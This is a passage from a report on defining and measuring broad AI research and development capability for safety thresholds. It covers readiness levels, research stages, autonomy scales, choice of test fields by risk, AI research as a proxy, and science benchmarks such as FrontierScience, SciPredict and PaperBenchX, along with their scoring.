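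Finally, other researchers must be able to use or reproduce the result. Trade secrets and failed experiments can qualify, provided that the knowledge does not stay in the researchers' heads. Knowledge may also stay inside an AI system, for example if it reliably picks good catalysts and nobody can explain how. The assessor can give the written record to an independent laboratory and ask it to repeat the work. If only the original system can repeat it, the result does not meet this criterion, but the assessor should still record the ability because it may give the developer a large advantage over rivals.

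### From a result to a technology

Turning a result into something that works outside the laboratory can take many more steps. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes a scale from 1 to 9 for measuring how far a technology has come. *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that many other organisations use the scale and some adapt the definitions to their own products. The table adapts the scale to a new battery electrolyte, the substance that carries charged particles between the electrodes.

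| Level | NASA's definition, shortened | Equivalent for an electrolyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Researchers publish a study of how a class of salts conducts charge |
| 2 | Concept formulated | A chemist proposes a mixture but has no experimental proof |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Measurements support the predicted conductivity and stability |
| 4 | Component validated in the laboratory | The mixture works in a small test cell |
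| 5 | Component validated in a relevant environment | A full-size cell works under simulated driving conditions |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated under critical conditions | A prototype battery pack works in extreme heat and cold |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in the actual operating environment | The pack works in a test vehicle on the road |
| 8 | Final system completed and qualified | The final pack passes all its tests |
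| 9 | System proven in use | Drivers use the battery every day |

These levels describe the technology but not who advanced it, so an assessor should record the levels at which the system started and finished, and what people contributed in between. The same step can also take much more work for one technology than for another. Software can reach its real operating environment as soon as someone installs it on a server, while a battery pack needs a factory, a vehicle and months of driving. A system that takes software to level 7 has therefore not shown that it could do the same with hardware.

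Some of the work at the higher levels is not R&D by the OECD's definition. A pilot plant counts while its main purpose is to gather engineering data, but not once it becomes an ordinary production unit. Tuning automatic welding equipment for maximum speed does not count either. These exclusions are awkward for a safety assessment, because a country gains little from one excellent missile if it cannot build more, and production engineering may determine whether it can. An assessor who adopts the OECD's definition should add production engineering as a separate item.

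### The stages of a project

The assessor also needs to know which parts of the work the system did. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a useful list that divides AI research into six phases and more than sixty tasks. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions of research tasks are too vague for this purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the six phases to classify the work that the company's researchers give to coding agents. The table shows the six phases alongside the electrolyte project.

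| Phase | In AI research | In an electrolyte project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to work on, continue and fund | Choose between a cheaper salt and a cheaper solvent, and decide when to give up |
| Design | Develop research ideas and specifications | Pick mixtures and plan the tests |
| Build | Write code and assemble datasets | Purify chemicals, assemble test cells and calibrate instruments |
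| Run | Carry out and monitor training and testing | Charge and discharge cells for weeks and watch for faults |
| Analyse | Interpret experiments and outside work | Explain why cells lost capacity and compare them with published results |
| Communicate | Report findings and decisions | Write a recipe that another laboratory can follow |

The headings fit a laboratory science quite well, but building and running involve very different work there than in AI research. An AI research agent can do most of both on a computer, while in chemistry someone has to handle materials, and many things can go wrong between a plan and a measurement. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that a system can translate a sound experimental design wrongly for a particular instrument, or that a robot can receive the right command and physically fail to carry it out. An automated scientist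 therefore has to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. For laboratory sciences, an assessor should score the decisions involved in building and running separately from the manual work.

Independent checking is worth adding as a stage because King wants different laboratories to reproduce results, rather than have the same equipment repeat them. Scaling up is also worth adding, and it matters much more for a chemical or a machine than for an idea in mathematics.

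Other lists divide the work differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study of AI researchers that also arrived at six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A system that excelled at reading the literature but could do nothing else would cover one of these categories, but only part of one phase in Epoch AI's list. A claim that a system can do "half of research" therefore means little without the list it is based on. Epoch AI's sensible rule for writing a list is to split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Epoch AI also warns that future systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which any list of human tasks would miss.

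### Four things to measure separately

Someone who says that an AI system "can do research" may be talking about any of four things:

- the number of fields in which it can work
- its ability to combine fields in one project
- the share of the stages that it completes without people
- the standard of its results

A system can be strong in one of three respects, the breadth of fields it covers, the stages of research it completes and the standard of its work, while being weak in the others. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structures of proteins, and a database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million of them. Its standard is very high, but people chose the problem and the system performs only one task. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, formed hypotheses, ran the experiments and revised its conclusions. It completed far more of the stages than AlphaFold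 2, but only in one narrow part of biology. A chatbot that discusses forty sciences but can't finish a project in any of them has breadth but little of the other two qualities.

King argues that assessors should report a system's autonomy separately from its capability, generality and reliability, because a fully autonomous system could still produce trivial or incorrect work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) similarly warns against equating wider coverage of the research process with reliable autonomous research.

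To count fields, an assessor needs a rule for deciding whether two projects belong to the same field. The OECD compares the knowledge they draw on, the things they study, the methods and training of their researchers, and the areas where people will apply the results. Its list has 42 fields in six groups. Counting electrochemistry and polymer chemistry as two fields would make a system look broader than using this list, which would probably put both under chemical sciences.

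Autonomy needs a separate score for each stage, because an average can hide a stage that the system cannot do. Epoch AI rates tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. King's scale also runs from 0 to 5 but rates whole systems, so the two are easy to confuse. A 4 on Epoch AI's scale means that AI completes most of one task under supervision, while a 4 on King's means that a system runs a whole research programme within a broad field.

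When Ding and colleagues had a second person classify the systems in their survey, the two raters agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about whether developers had released their code and records. An assessor can reduce such disagreement by counting specific events, such as human interventions.

The standard for results should specify a comparison group and the number of attempts. "Expert level" could mean the level of a typical university group or of the best team in the world. A system that produces one good paper in a thousand tries is far less reliable than one that succeeds every second time, but someone who sees only the good paper cannot tell which system produced it. The system should not grade its own work. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reports that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as the judge.

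### Work that combines fields

Scholars of interdisciplinarity commonly distinguish research in which several fields contribute side by side from research that integrates them. Broad research capability includes the ability to do the second kind. For an assessor's purposes, a project is cross-disciplinary if its result depends on combining the knowledge or methods of two or more fields, so that specialists could not have reached it by working separately and then putting their parts together.

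Suppose a system designs a good battery and a good assembly robot in separate tasks. It has shown competence in two fields. If the robot tears a soft film in the battery, someone has to change the film, the gripper or both, and the best change depends on the chemistry and the mechanics together. Only a test that includes a problem like this shows whether the system can combine the fields.

King recounts how Don Swanson formed a new hypothesis in 1986 by combining two separate bodies of research. Some papers linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, but no publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome directly. Both literatures belonged broadly to medicine, however, and the connection was still only a hypothesis. Designing a battery together with its robot would involve fields that are further apart,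 and the result would have to work.

A model that has read the literature of every field might have an advantage over specialists on problems that combine several fields, but the assessor should test this rather than assume it. One way is to give the model each part of a problem separately and then the whole problem. If it solves the parts but not the whole, it has many skills but little ability to combine them.

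### A worked example

A battery company might want an electrolyte that costs 30 per cent less than its current one. Batteries made with it must hold as much charge after 1,000 cycles as the company's existing batteries and be no more likely to catch fire. The assessor writes these conditions down before work begins, so that nobody can later count a cheap electrolyte that ruins the battery within a month as a success.

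In the simplest case, a chemist asks a model which salts other groups have tried, then has it correct a data-analysis program and comment on a draft paper. The chemist judges every answer and decides what to do next. This is assistance, even if it saves weeks of work, and the assessor should measure it as uplift.

An agent completes a stage if, for example, a chemist proposes a search for a cheaper solvent and leaves the search to the agent. The agent might simulate 10,000 mixtures, notice that some simulations give impossible values, fix them and return twenty candidates with reasons. It has then done most of the design phase, but the chemist provided the hypothesis and will decide what to do next. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) classes such systems as automated research assistants, which complete predefined stages while people provide the direction. OpenAI's "automated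 research intern" also fits this description, since OpenAI defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

A system can complete several stages of the project without doing the whole project. In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. Such a laboratory could design, run and analyse electrolyte experiments by itself, using a list of ingredients that the chemist has approved. But if nothing on the list were cheap enough, it would keep searching the same list.

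A system would have to start from the company's goal and decide for itself what to try. It might discover that changing the solvents saves little and turn to the salt instead. It might work out that the first cells failed because of a leaking seal rather than bad chemistry. It might then reject its best salt because the salt reacts with moisture, and drying the factory's air would cost more than the salt saves. That decision combines chemistry, process engineering and accounting. The project would end with cells that meet the company's conditions and a recipe that another laboratory has followed successfully.

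People could still assemble the cells. Human research leaders often rely on technicians, and few people would say the technicians led the project. The assessor can log every human contribution as labour, permission or an idea. If people supplied only labour and permission, the system can still be credited with doing the project, but if they had to supply an important idea, it completed only some of the stages. Some entries will be borderline, since a technician's remark that a seal looks wet may help as much as an idea. Two people should therefore classify the log independently and report how often they disagreed.

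### A model definition

The following definition puts these pieces together:

> An AI system has broad research and development capability if it can complete research projects in most of a stated list of fields, including projects that combine fields. People may set each project's goal, budget and limits, give permission and do physical work that the system specifies, but they may not supply important ideas or choose the system's next steps. The results must be new and at least as good as what an expert team would achieve with the same time and money, and independent laboratories or experts must be able to reproduce them. The system must succeed at a stated rate, and some projects must end in a working prototype.

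This still leaves the assessor with several choices:

- **The fields.** "Most" means little if the list contains ten kinds of computing and one kind of chemistry.
- **The expert team.** Anthropic's threshold refers to large, leading teams. An ordinary university group is a much lower standard, and would give an earlier warning.
- **The cost.** Equal cost is stricter than Anthropic's factor of five. A government that badly wanted a new weapon might pay far more than either.
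- **The success rate.** One success in ten may be plenty in mathematics, where a computer can reject bad proofs cheaply. It is much less useful if every attempt occupies a laboratory for a year.
- **The prototype.** Level 4 on NASA's scale requires only a laboratory demonstration. Level 7 would say much more about real technology, but a test that goes so far may take years.
- **Copying and production.** The definition excludes reverse engineering because it requires new results, and it stops before mass production. An assessor concerned with military power may want to include both.
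- **Human direction.** A system that needed people to choose its next steps would not qualify, however much uplift it gave them. An assessor who wants to include uplift needs a second definition.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but they usually concern most of the intellectual or economically valuable work people do. Much of that work, such as teaching children or negotiating a lease, has nothing to do with research. A system could therefore meet the model definition without being AGI. The reverse is also possible, because a system that matched typical workers in most occupations might still be mediocre at research. If a company announces that it has built AGI, an assessor will need to know whether the company's definition includes the work of expert research teams, and whether anyone has tested the system on that work.

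## Choosing the fields to test

An assessor can test for broad research capability by sampling many fields and estimating from the results how widely a system can do research, or by testing one proxy field thoroughly and inferring the system's ability in the others. Anthropic uses AI research as its proxy.

Sampling takes a lot of work. In *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from UniPat AI, agents try to reproduce results from 93 scientific papers. Building it took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours per task. For the science edition of Terminal-Bench, a Stanford-led benchmark that came out in August 2026, researchers proposed 920 tasks and only 70 made it into the first release. All of these tasks run on computers, and laboratory tasks would presumably take much more work.

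Testing a proxy field takes fewer resources but requires two assumptions, either of which could be true without the other. Suppose an assessor uses AI research as a proxy for dangerous robotics research. If a system fails at AI research, the assessor can conclude that it can't do the robotics research only if systems become good at AI research first. If it succeeds, the assessor can conclude that it could do the robotics research too only if the skill transfers from one field to the other.

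### Choosing fields by risk

Karnofsky proposes five criteria for deciding whether a capability deserves a threshold:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to put society at risk.
- Reducing the risk could take demanding safeguards, such as security that keeps out state-backed thieves. If a cheap fix exists, developers can simply apply it.
- Without those safeguards, there is a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
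- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest test that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky names robotics and surveillance as fields that might eventually need thresholds, but he does not score them, and he does not discuss energy, which is on Anthropic's list. An assessor might score the three fields like this:

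| Criterion | Robotics | Surveillance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible threat | Cheaper autonomous weapons, and arms factories that need few workers | New ways for a state to identify and track its critics | A strategic advantage for whoever gets cheap power first |
| Demanding safeguards | Yes, because warehouses and armies need much of the same research | Yes, because governments are the likeliest abusers | Yes, and restricting clean-energy research would itself do harm |
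| High damage | Plausible in a war, once factories have built the machines | Severe but hard to price | Speculative |
| Testability | Good in simulation, slow with real machines | Good, using footage of volunteers | Fair for battery cells, poor for reactors |
| Nearness | Software soon, hardware later | Soonest, since most of the work is software | Simulations soon, power stations much later |

On these scores, surveillance has the strongest case for an early threshold, although Anthropic does not give it as an example. The main difficulty is estimating the damage in dollars. Karnofsky had the same problem with political persuasion, since nobody knows what a manipulated election costs, but he included it because harm on the necessary scale was at least plausible. An assessor could treat surveillance the same way. The test would have to involve research, such as inventing a method to recognise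 people by their walk in poor footage, rather than searching footage with an existing tool.

Robotics scores lower on damage because Karnofsky's criterion requires the potential damage to remain high even after society has reacted to the first systems. Rivals would have some time to respond while a country built factories for its new weapons. But robotics is also important in a way the five criteria don't cover, because better robots could do laboratory work, which would remove one of the main limits on AI systems in chemistry and biology.

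Energy is the weakest danger sign of the three, but it would still help test breadth because so much of the work is physical and slow. Immunology would help for the same reason. If an assessor picked fields only by risk, a system could do well in all of them without having broad ability, particularly if the fields all relied on the same programming skills.

### The case for AI research as the proxy

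Karnofsky left other research fields off his main list partly because he expects AI research to give an earlier warning. He thinks developers are especially likely to train their models for AI research. According to Toner and colleagues, AI companies' staff know their models' strengths and weaknesses, and when they build and test new models, the use they think of most readily is their own research. One employee at the workshop behind their report had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

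AI research also gives fast feedback. A researcher can change a small training program and see the effect within hours, while a battery chemist may wait weeks to find out how a cell ages. Fast feedback helps the system during a project and lets the developer generate many more practice problems with known outcomes. Because AI research needs little physical work, an agent can do most of it without robots or technicians.

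The same features make testing easier. A developer already has the computers and the staff who can write realistic tasks. Outsiders have also built tests, such as MLE-bench, in which agents enter machine-learning competitions. The best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Karnofsky adds that AI research could show whether AI systems working together can handle long projects, come up with creative ideas and deal with unexpected problems, all of which matter in every field.

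Apart from its value as a proxy, AI research is worth testing because a system that is useless at chemistry might still help to build a successor that is excellent at it. Anthropic argues that automated AI research could therefore make all the other threats develop very quickly. Experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely this was, with some expecting rapid progress towards very advanced systems and others expecting a plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works.

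### Does AI research come first?

In 2026, AI systems may have achieved more in mathematics than in open-ended AI research, the reverse of the expected order. That would not be very surprising, because some of Karnofsky's reasons for expecting AI research to come early apply even more strongly to mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, and a mathematician needs neither a laboratory nor an expensive training run.

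The Terminal-Bench results give this some support. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 33.3 per cent of its attempts in the mathematical sciences and 21.4 per cent overall. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 31.4 per cent in the mathematical sciences and 22.4 per cent overall. In AI research, experts rejected both papers by an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that human reviewers judged papers from ScientistTwo, which used the same model for its coding and experiments, to be comparable to accepted conference papers. Some of the apparent gap between mathematics and AI research may therefore come from how people set up the agents.

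Few mathematical results are dangerous in themselves, but codebreaking and missile guidance both depend heavily on mathematics. If a system fails at AI research, an assessor can't safely conclude that it would also fail at codebreaking or missile guidance. Adding mathematics as a second proxy would be an easy improvement, because computers can check much of the work.

### Does the skill transfer?

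Skill in AI research may be of limited use in fields that depend on hands-on laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* examines 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. Epoch AI judged that only six of them, such as writing articles and grant applications, can be done with abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes.

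Epoch AI says these labels are guesses, and the standard is strict. Planning a study of a disease is labeled as something abstract reasoning alone cannot do, although an agent with a computer and a good memory for the project might do most of it. The list is better evidence that researchers need many skills than that AI systems lack them. Still, an agent that has only learned to tune training programs has had no practice in other research skills, such as noticing that a cell culture smells wrong.

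Agents have some trouble even in sciences that run on computers. In *PaperBenchX*, an agent reproducing a result about an antenna has to build an electromagnetic model in specialist software, and one reproducing a chemistry result may have to choose how finely to approximate the behaviour of electrons. A simulation can run without errors and give believable numbers while representing the wrong physical system. Agents often made good progress building and running their simulations but then failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

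*PaperBenchX* doesn't measure transfer, because it has no matching set of AI research tasks, and comparing its results with those of other benchmarks can be misleading. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, another test of reproducing papers, is now considered solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a different set of tools and instructions. But agents in CORE-Bench start with the paper's original code, while agents in PaperBenchX must write their own, which could account for much of the difference in scores.

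An assessor could test transfer directly by giving several generations of models the same tasks in AI research and in a laboratory science. If scores in AI research tripled while scores in the laboratory science hardly moved, the AI research scores would be a poor proxy for ability in the laboratory science. If the laboratory scores rose a year later, the AI research scores would be a useful early warning.

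### The argument from broad automation

Epoch AI also doubts that research will be AI's most important use. It estimates that public and private research added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. That was about a fifth of the growth in output per worker, which averaged about 1.9 per cent a year. Investment in machines, buildings and other capital accounted for about half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explained much of the rest. Replacing labour throughout the economy would therefore add far more output than replacing researchers alone.

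Epoch AI then argues that broad automation will also come before automated research. To take over a researcher's whole job, an AI system must use ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, manage a long project and often handle equipment. A system with all these skills could already do many more routine jobs. The public would therefore see large disruptions to work well before AI took over research, so Epoch AI concludes that ordinary work skills are probably more important to track than research skills. It doubts that AI research would be an exception, because new ideas may be of little use without more computing power for experiments.

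One reply is that economic value is the wrong measure for a safety threshold. Automating shops and offices might add more to national income than automating weapons research, but it would change the military balance much less. This seems right for a threshold like Anthropic's, which is about international security, but it does not address Epoch AI's claim about the order of events.

There are other replies to that claim. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so if capable AI systems are scarce and expensive at first, companies have a strong reason to use them for AI research. Mistakes also matter less in research. It may be worth trying a hundred bad ideas to find one brilliant one, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right. Few laws require a human to do AI research. Epoch AI also concentrates on replacing researchers completely, but a team that kept people for the hardest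 tasks and automated the rest could still work much faster.

These replies are strongest for AI research. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold also suggests that AI may become capable in this field before others, though the company relied partly on a forecast. There is much less reason to expect medicine or energy to follow soon, because so much of their research needs physical work, equipment and official permission. An assessor should therefore test AI research often, but should not use the results to prove or rule out ability in other fields.

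### How uneven the fields are

Test results from other fields vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, collects many of them. *PRBench* (2026) has 30 physics tasks based on papers from 11 subfields. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers astrophysics because most astrophysicists work entirely on computers, so an agent can have all the tools it needs.

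| Test | What the system does | Models | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | Answers more than 2,700 chemistry questions | 2025 or earlier | Beats the average human expert | Stanford HAI |
| UnivEARTH | Answers 140 questions about Earth observation | 2025 or earlier | 33% correct; its code fails 58% of the time | Stanford HAI |
| PaperArena | Answers research questions by combining several papers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.8%, against 83.5% for PhD experts | Stanford HAI |
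| BixBench | Analyses biological data | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 17% | Stanford HAI |
| ReplicationBench | Reproduces astrophysics papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | Ye and colleagues |
| PRBench | Reproduces physics papers | March 2026 or earlier | 34% overall; no paper from start to finish | *PRBench* |
| Terminal-Bench, science edition | Completes research workflows in five sciences | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | Terminal-Bench |
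| PaperBenchX | Reproduces results in 12 areas | Ten set-ups, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 14% of tasks in full | *PaperBenchX* |

AI's better results in chemistry than in astrophysics may reflect the type of work more than the field, because the chemistry test consists of questions and the astrophysics test of whole papers. Stanford HAI notes that even within chemistry, the models that beat human experts on average still struggle with some basic tasks.

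Some of the scores are also old. The *AI Index* gives a figure below 20 per cent for astrophysics, while the detailed results of Ye and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 22 per cent, and neither figure covers the models of late 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that almost all the tests it reviews used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. *PaperBenchX* included both models, and the best set-up still fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, although the highest average score for partial progress was 59 per cent. Seventy-one of the results were not fully reproduced by any of the ten set-ups.

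A fairer comparison of fields uses one system and one type of test. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 31.4 per cent of its attempts in the mathematical sciences and 14.8 per cent in engineering. The difference is large, but each science had only about 14 tasks on average. Reviewers also rejected tasks that the newest models could solve easily. If they rejected many tasks in one science and few in another, the remaining tasks would make the two sciences look more alike than they are.

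To compare fields, an assessor should match tasks by how hard they are for people. Ye and colleagues rate each task by how long it would take an expert who did not write the paper, from a few minutes to several weeks. If a chemistry task and a robotics task would each take an expert three days, they would make a reasonable pair, even if current models could easily do one of them.

### A sampling grid

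A grid shows which parts of research a set of tests covers. Each row is a field and each column is a stage of research. The example below combines Epoch AI's phases into broader stages and adds a stage for scaling up. Each cell gives one possible task.

| Field | Decide and design | Build and run | Analyse and check | Scale up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Choose which of ten training ideas to try | Train a small model with the best one | Explain why a gain vanished in a second run | Make the idea work in a larger model |
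| Mathematics | Pick a conjecture that looks provable | Write a proof | Find the error in a flawed proof | Not applicable |
| Surveillance | Plan a way to recognise volunteers by their walk | Build and train the program | Measure its errors in bad light | Run it on a hundred cameras |
| Robotics | Design a gripper for soft films | Program it and direct its assembly | Find out why it drops one film in twenty | Keep it working for a full factory shift |
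| Batteries | Choose salts and solvents | Direct technicians as they make cells | Explain why cells lose capacity | Plan production of a thousand litres |
| Immunology | Design an experiment to separate two theories of an allergy | Direct a laboratory through it | Spot contaminated samples | Write instructions that other laboratories can follow |

The rows should include the riskiest fields and some that differ greatly from them. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs tend to come in fields with plenty of well-organised data, such as structural biology. Weather forecasting, which has decades of records, has advanced quickly, while agricultural science still has few shared datasets. So at least one row should be a field with poor data.

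A benchmark can also cover many rows of the grid and still test a narrow range of research. *PaperBenchX* covers 12 research areas, but eight of them concern radio equipment or optics, and only one concerns robotics. All 12 rely on simulation or other computing, so an assessor who used this benchmark alone would leave the laboratory cells of the grid empty. The benchmark also gives the agent the claim to reproduce, so it can't show whether a system would choose a worthwhile question.

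Measuring a system's success rate precisely takes many tasks in each cell of the grid. If a system succeeds on 5 out of 10 tasks in a cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19 to 81 per cent. With 20 successes out of 40, it still runs from about 34 to 66 per cent. At ten expert hours per task, preparing 10 tasks for each of the 23 usable cells above would take 2,300 hours, and laboratory tasks would take longer.

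A cheaper plan is to run a few whole projects in every field and add single-stage tasks where the system fails. The whole projects are essential because small weaknesses at each stage add up. If a system gets through each of four stages 80 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes only 41 per cent of projects. The single-stage tasks then help find the cause. Similarly, *PaperBenchX* scores modelling, execution and validation separately.

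The assessor should publish the results for every cell, because a high average can hide a field in which the system can do nothing. It would also be sensible to keep one or two fields secret until the test begins. Otherwise a developer could train its model heavily in the listed fields, and good results there would be little evidence of its ability in unlisted fields.

### Tasks that need two fields

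The grid covers each field separately, and each task in *PaperBenchX* belongs to a single area. To test whether a system can combine fields, an assessor needs a problem that specialists cannot solve without working together, plus easier versions to show why a system failed.

Take the robot that tears a soft film inside a battery. A thin film lets the battery hold more charge but tears easily, and a fast gripper makes more batteries an hour but pulls harder. The assessor sets targets for charge, speed and torn films that no one can meet by changing only the film or only the gripper. The task then comes in four versions:

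| Version | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Chemistry only | Design a film that survives a stated pull |
| Robotics only | Design a gripper for a film of stated strength |
| Both, unconnected | Do the two tasks above in one session |
| Combined | Meet all the targets by changing the film, the gripper or both |

Each single-field version supplies the one number that the system would otherwise need from the other field. If a system fails one of them, it lacks the basic skill, and its result on the combined task is little evidence of whether it can integrate the fields. The unconnected version controls for the combined task's greater length. A system might fail the combined task because it loses track of a long job, and in that case it should struggle with the unconnected version too.

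Suppose a system succeeds 80 per cent of the time in chemistry and 70 per cent in robotics. If its failures are independent, it should manage both about 56 per cent of the time. If it scores close to 56 per cent on the unconnected version but only 20 per cent on the combined one, the most likely explanation is that it has trouble combining the fields. The two longer versions must have the same budget and tools for the comparison to be fair.

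The assessor should try the combined task on people first. A chemist and a roboticist who can't talk to each other should usually fail, and a pair who work together should usually succeed. If the separated pair succeed, the task does not need both fields. If the joint pair fail, it may be too hard.

A first version could test designs in simulation, then check the best ones physically. The assessor should also change the materials and dimensions from those in published work so that the system can't copy a known solution. One such task is weak evidence, so a good set would include several pairs of fields, some closely related, such as immunology and statistics, and some far apart. It should also include risky combinations, such as a small drone that has to follow a volunteer through a crowd, where the camera, flight controls and battery all limit one another.

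## Tests with answers that can be checked

The easiest tasks to run for such a grid are those with a known answer, or at least a score that a computer can calculate. A developer can run thousands of them overnight and repeat them on every new model. But whoever writes such a task has already done part of the research by choosing a question and establishing that it has an answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests AI on unsolved problems in the theoretical sciences, says that tests with known answers measure "demanding prerequisites for research".

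### What a pass or a failure shows

A prerequisite is an ability a system needs to do research, such as finding the flaw in a calculation. A system that keeps failing tests of a prerequisite probably can't do the research either, but passing them shows only that it has that one ability.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system can do expert work in chemistry, and gives it an exam. Suppose also that 95 per cent of systems that can do such work would pass, as would 60 per cent of those that can't. A failure would lower the assessor's estimate from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, while a pass would raise it only to about 61 per cent.

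A failure is good evidence only if research requires the ability tested, the assessor got the model's best performance, and the answer key is right.

### Questions written by experts

FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Medallists and coaches from international science Olympiads wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, whose answers are a number, a formula or a short phrase. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates wrote the 60 research questions. Each of these represents part of a research project and should take at least three to five hours.

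In one research question, the model has to explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based dye changes its electronic structure and reactivity, and how chemists make the change. Answers run to several paragraphs, so each question has a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, worth ten points in total. An answer needs seven points to count as a success. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes an answer to the dye question that earned a point for explaining the limits of the traditional synthesis but no points on the newer synthesis.

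In December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on the Olympiad questions and 25 per cent on the research questions. The older GPT-5 also scored 25 per cent on the research questions. GPT-5.2 scored 18 per cent on them at a lower reasoning setting, so an assessor who used only that setting would have underrated it.

Later scores are higher. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3 per cent on the research questions. Apodex, an AI developer, reports that its Apodex-1.0-H system scored 46.7 per cent on the research questions and 87.4 per cent on the Olympiad questions. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) claims the best research score among the systems it compares. But Apodex's systems are built to search the web, whereas Wang and colleagues tested models without browsing, so some of the improvement may come from the search tools.

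These scores don't show whether a system matches expert scientists, because Wang and colleagues did not have people take the test. They also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, which probably lowers those models' scores relative to their rivals'.

### Predicting experiments

Researchers often choose their next experiment partly by guessing what each candidate would show. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make such guesses, using 405 tasks that experts wrote from experiments in papers published after 31 March 2025. The model reads how the researchers set up an experiment and predicts the outcome by choosing an option, writing an explanation or giving a number. A number must fall within an acceptable range. The model can't search the web, because it might find the paper. The whole set took experts 7,380 hours, or about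 18 hours per task.

Models got 14 to 26 per cent of the outcomes right, and human experts about 20 per cent. The worst models may have done little better than chance. Forty per cent of the questions are multiple choice, with three or four options, so if each has one right option, random guessing would score 10 to 13 per cent on the whole test. As of March 2026, Scale AI, the company behind the test, ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first with 25.3 per cent, but the ranking included no models from 2026.

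A low score on SciPredict is weak evidence against research ability, because human experts get similar scores and still do research well. A more revealing result was that the experts, unlike the models, knew which outcomes they could predict. The experts' accuracy was about 5 per cent when they thought a prediction was impossible without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent when they thought it was very feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20 per cent in both cases.

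A chemist with this judgement can skip experiments whose results are predictable and spend the laboratory's time on the others. An assessor should therefore pay more attention to this judgement than to the overall score and test current models for it. The test would need questions from newer papers, since the old ones may be in the training data of models trained in 2026.

### When a model does the marking

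Paying experts to mark thousands of long answers would be very expensive, so both of these tests use a language model for at least some of the marking. In FrontierScience, GPT-5 marked every answer, including its own. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5's marks did not differ meaningfully from those of people using the same rubrics. They still consider rubrics less objective than checking a number, and say the results depend on how capable the marker is.

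SciPredict has a similar weakness, since Gemini 3 Pro marked the written explanations and also came first overall. Sehwag and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the answers again and found no statistically significant difference in the scores. This makes it unlikely that Gemini favoured its own answers, but both models could still make the same chemistry mistake and reward the same wrong answer.

Rubrics can also penalise originality, because a model that finds a better route to the answer than the question's author expected might miss several of the listed points. A cut-off makes the results somewhat arbitrary, since an answer with 6.5 points counts the same as one with none. An assessor can check for these problems by having experts mark a random sample of answers without seeing the grading model's marks. If the experts often disagree with the grading model, they should mark the rest too.

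### Advanced mathematics and faulty answer keys

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level mathematics. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model in July 2025, o4-mini, solved 6.3 per cent of Tier 4. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name solved 97.6 per cent about 14 months later.

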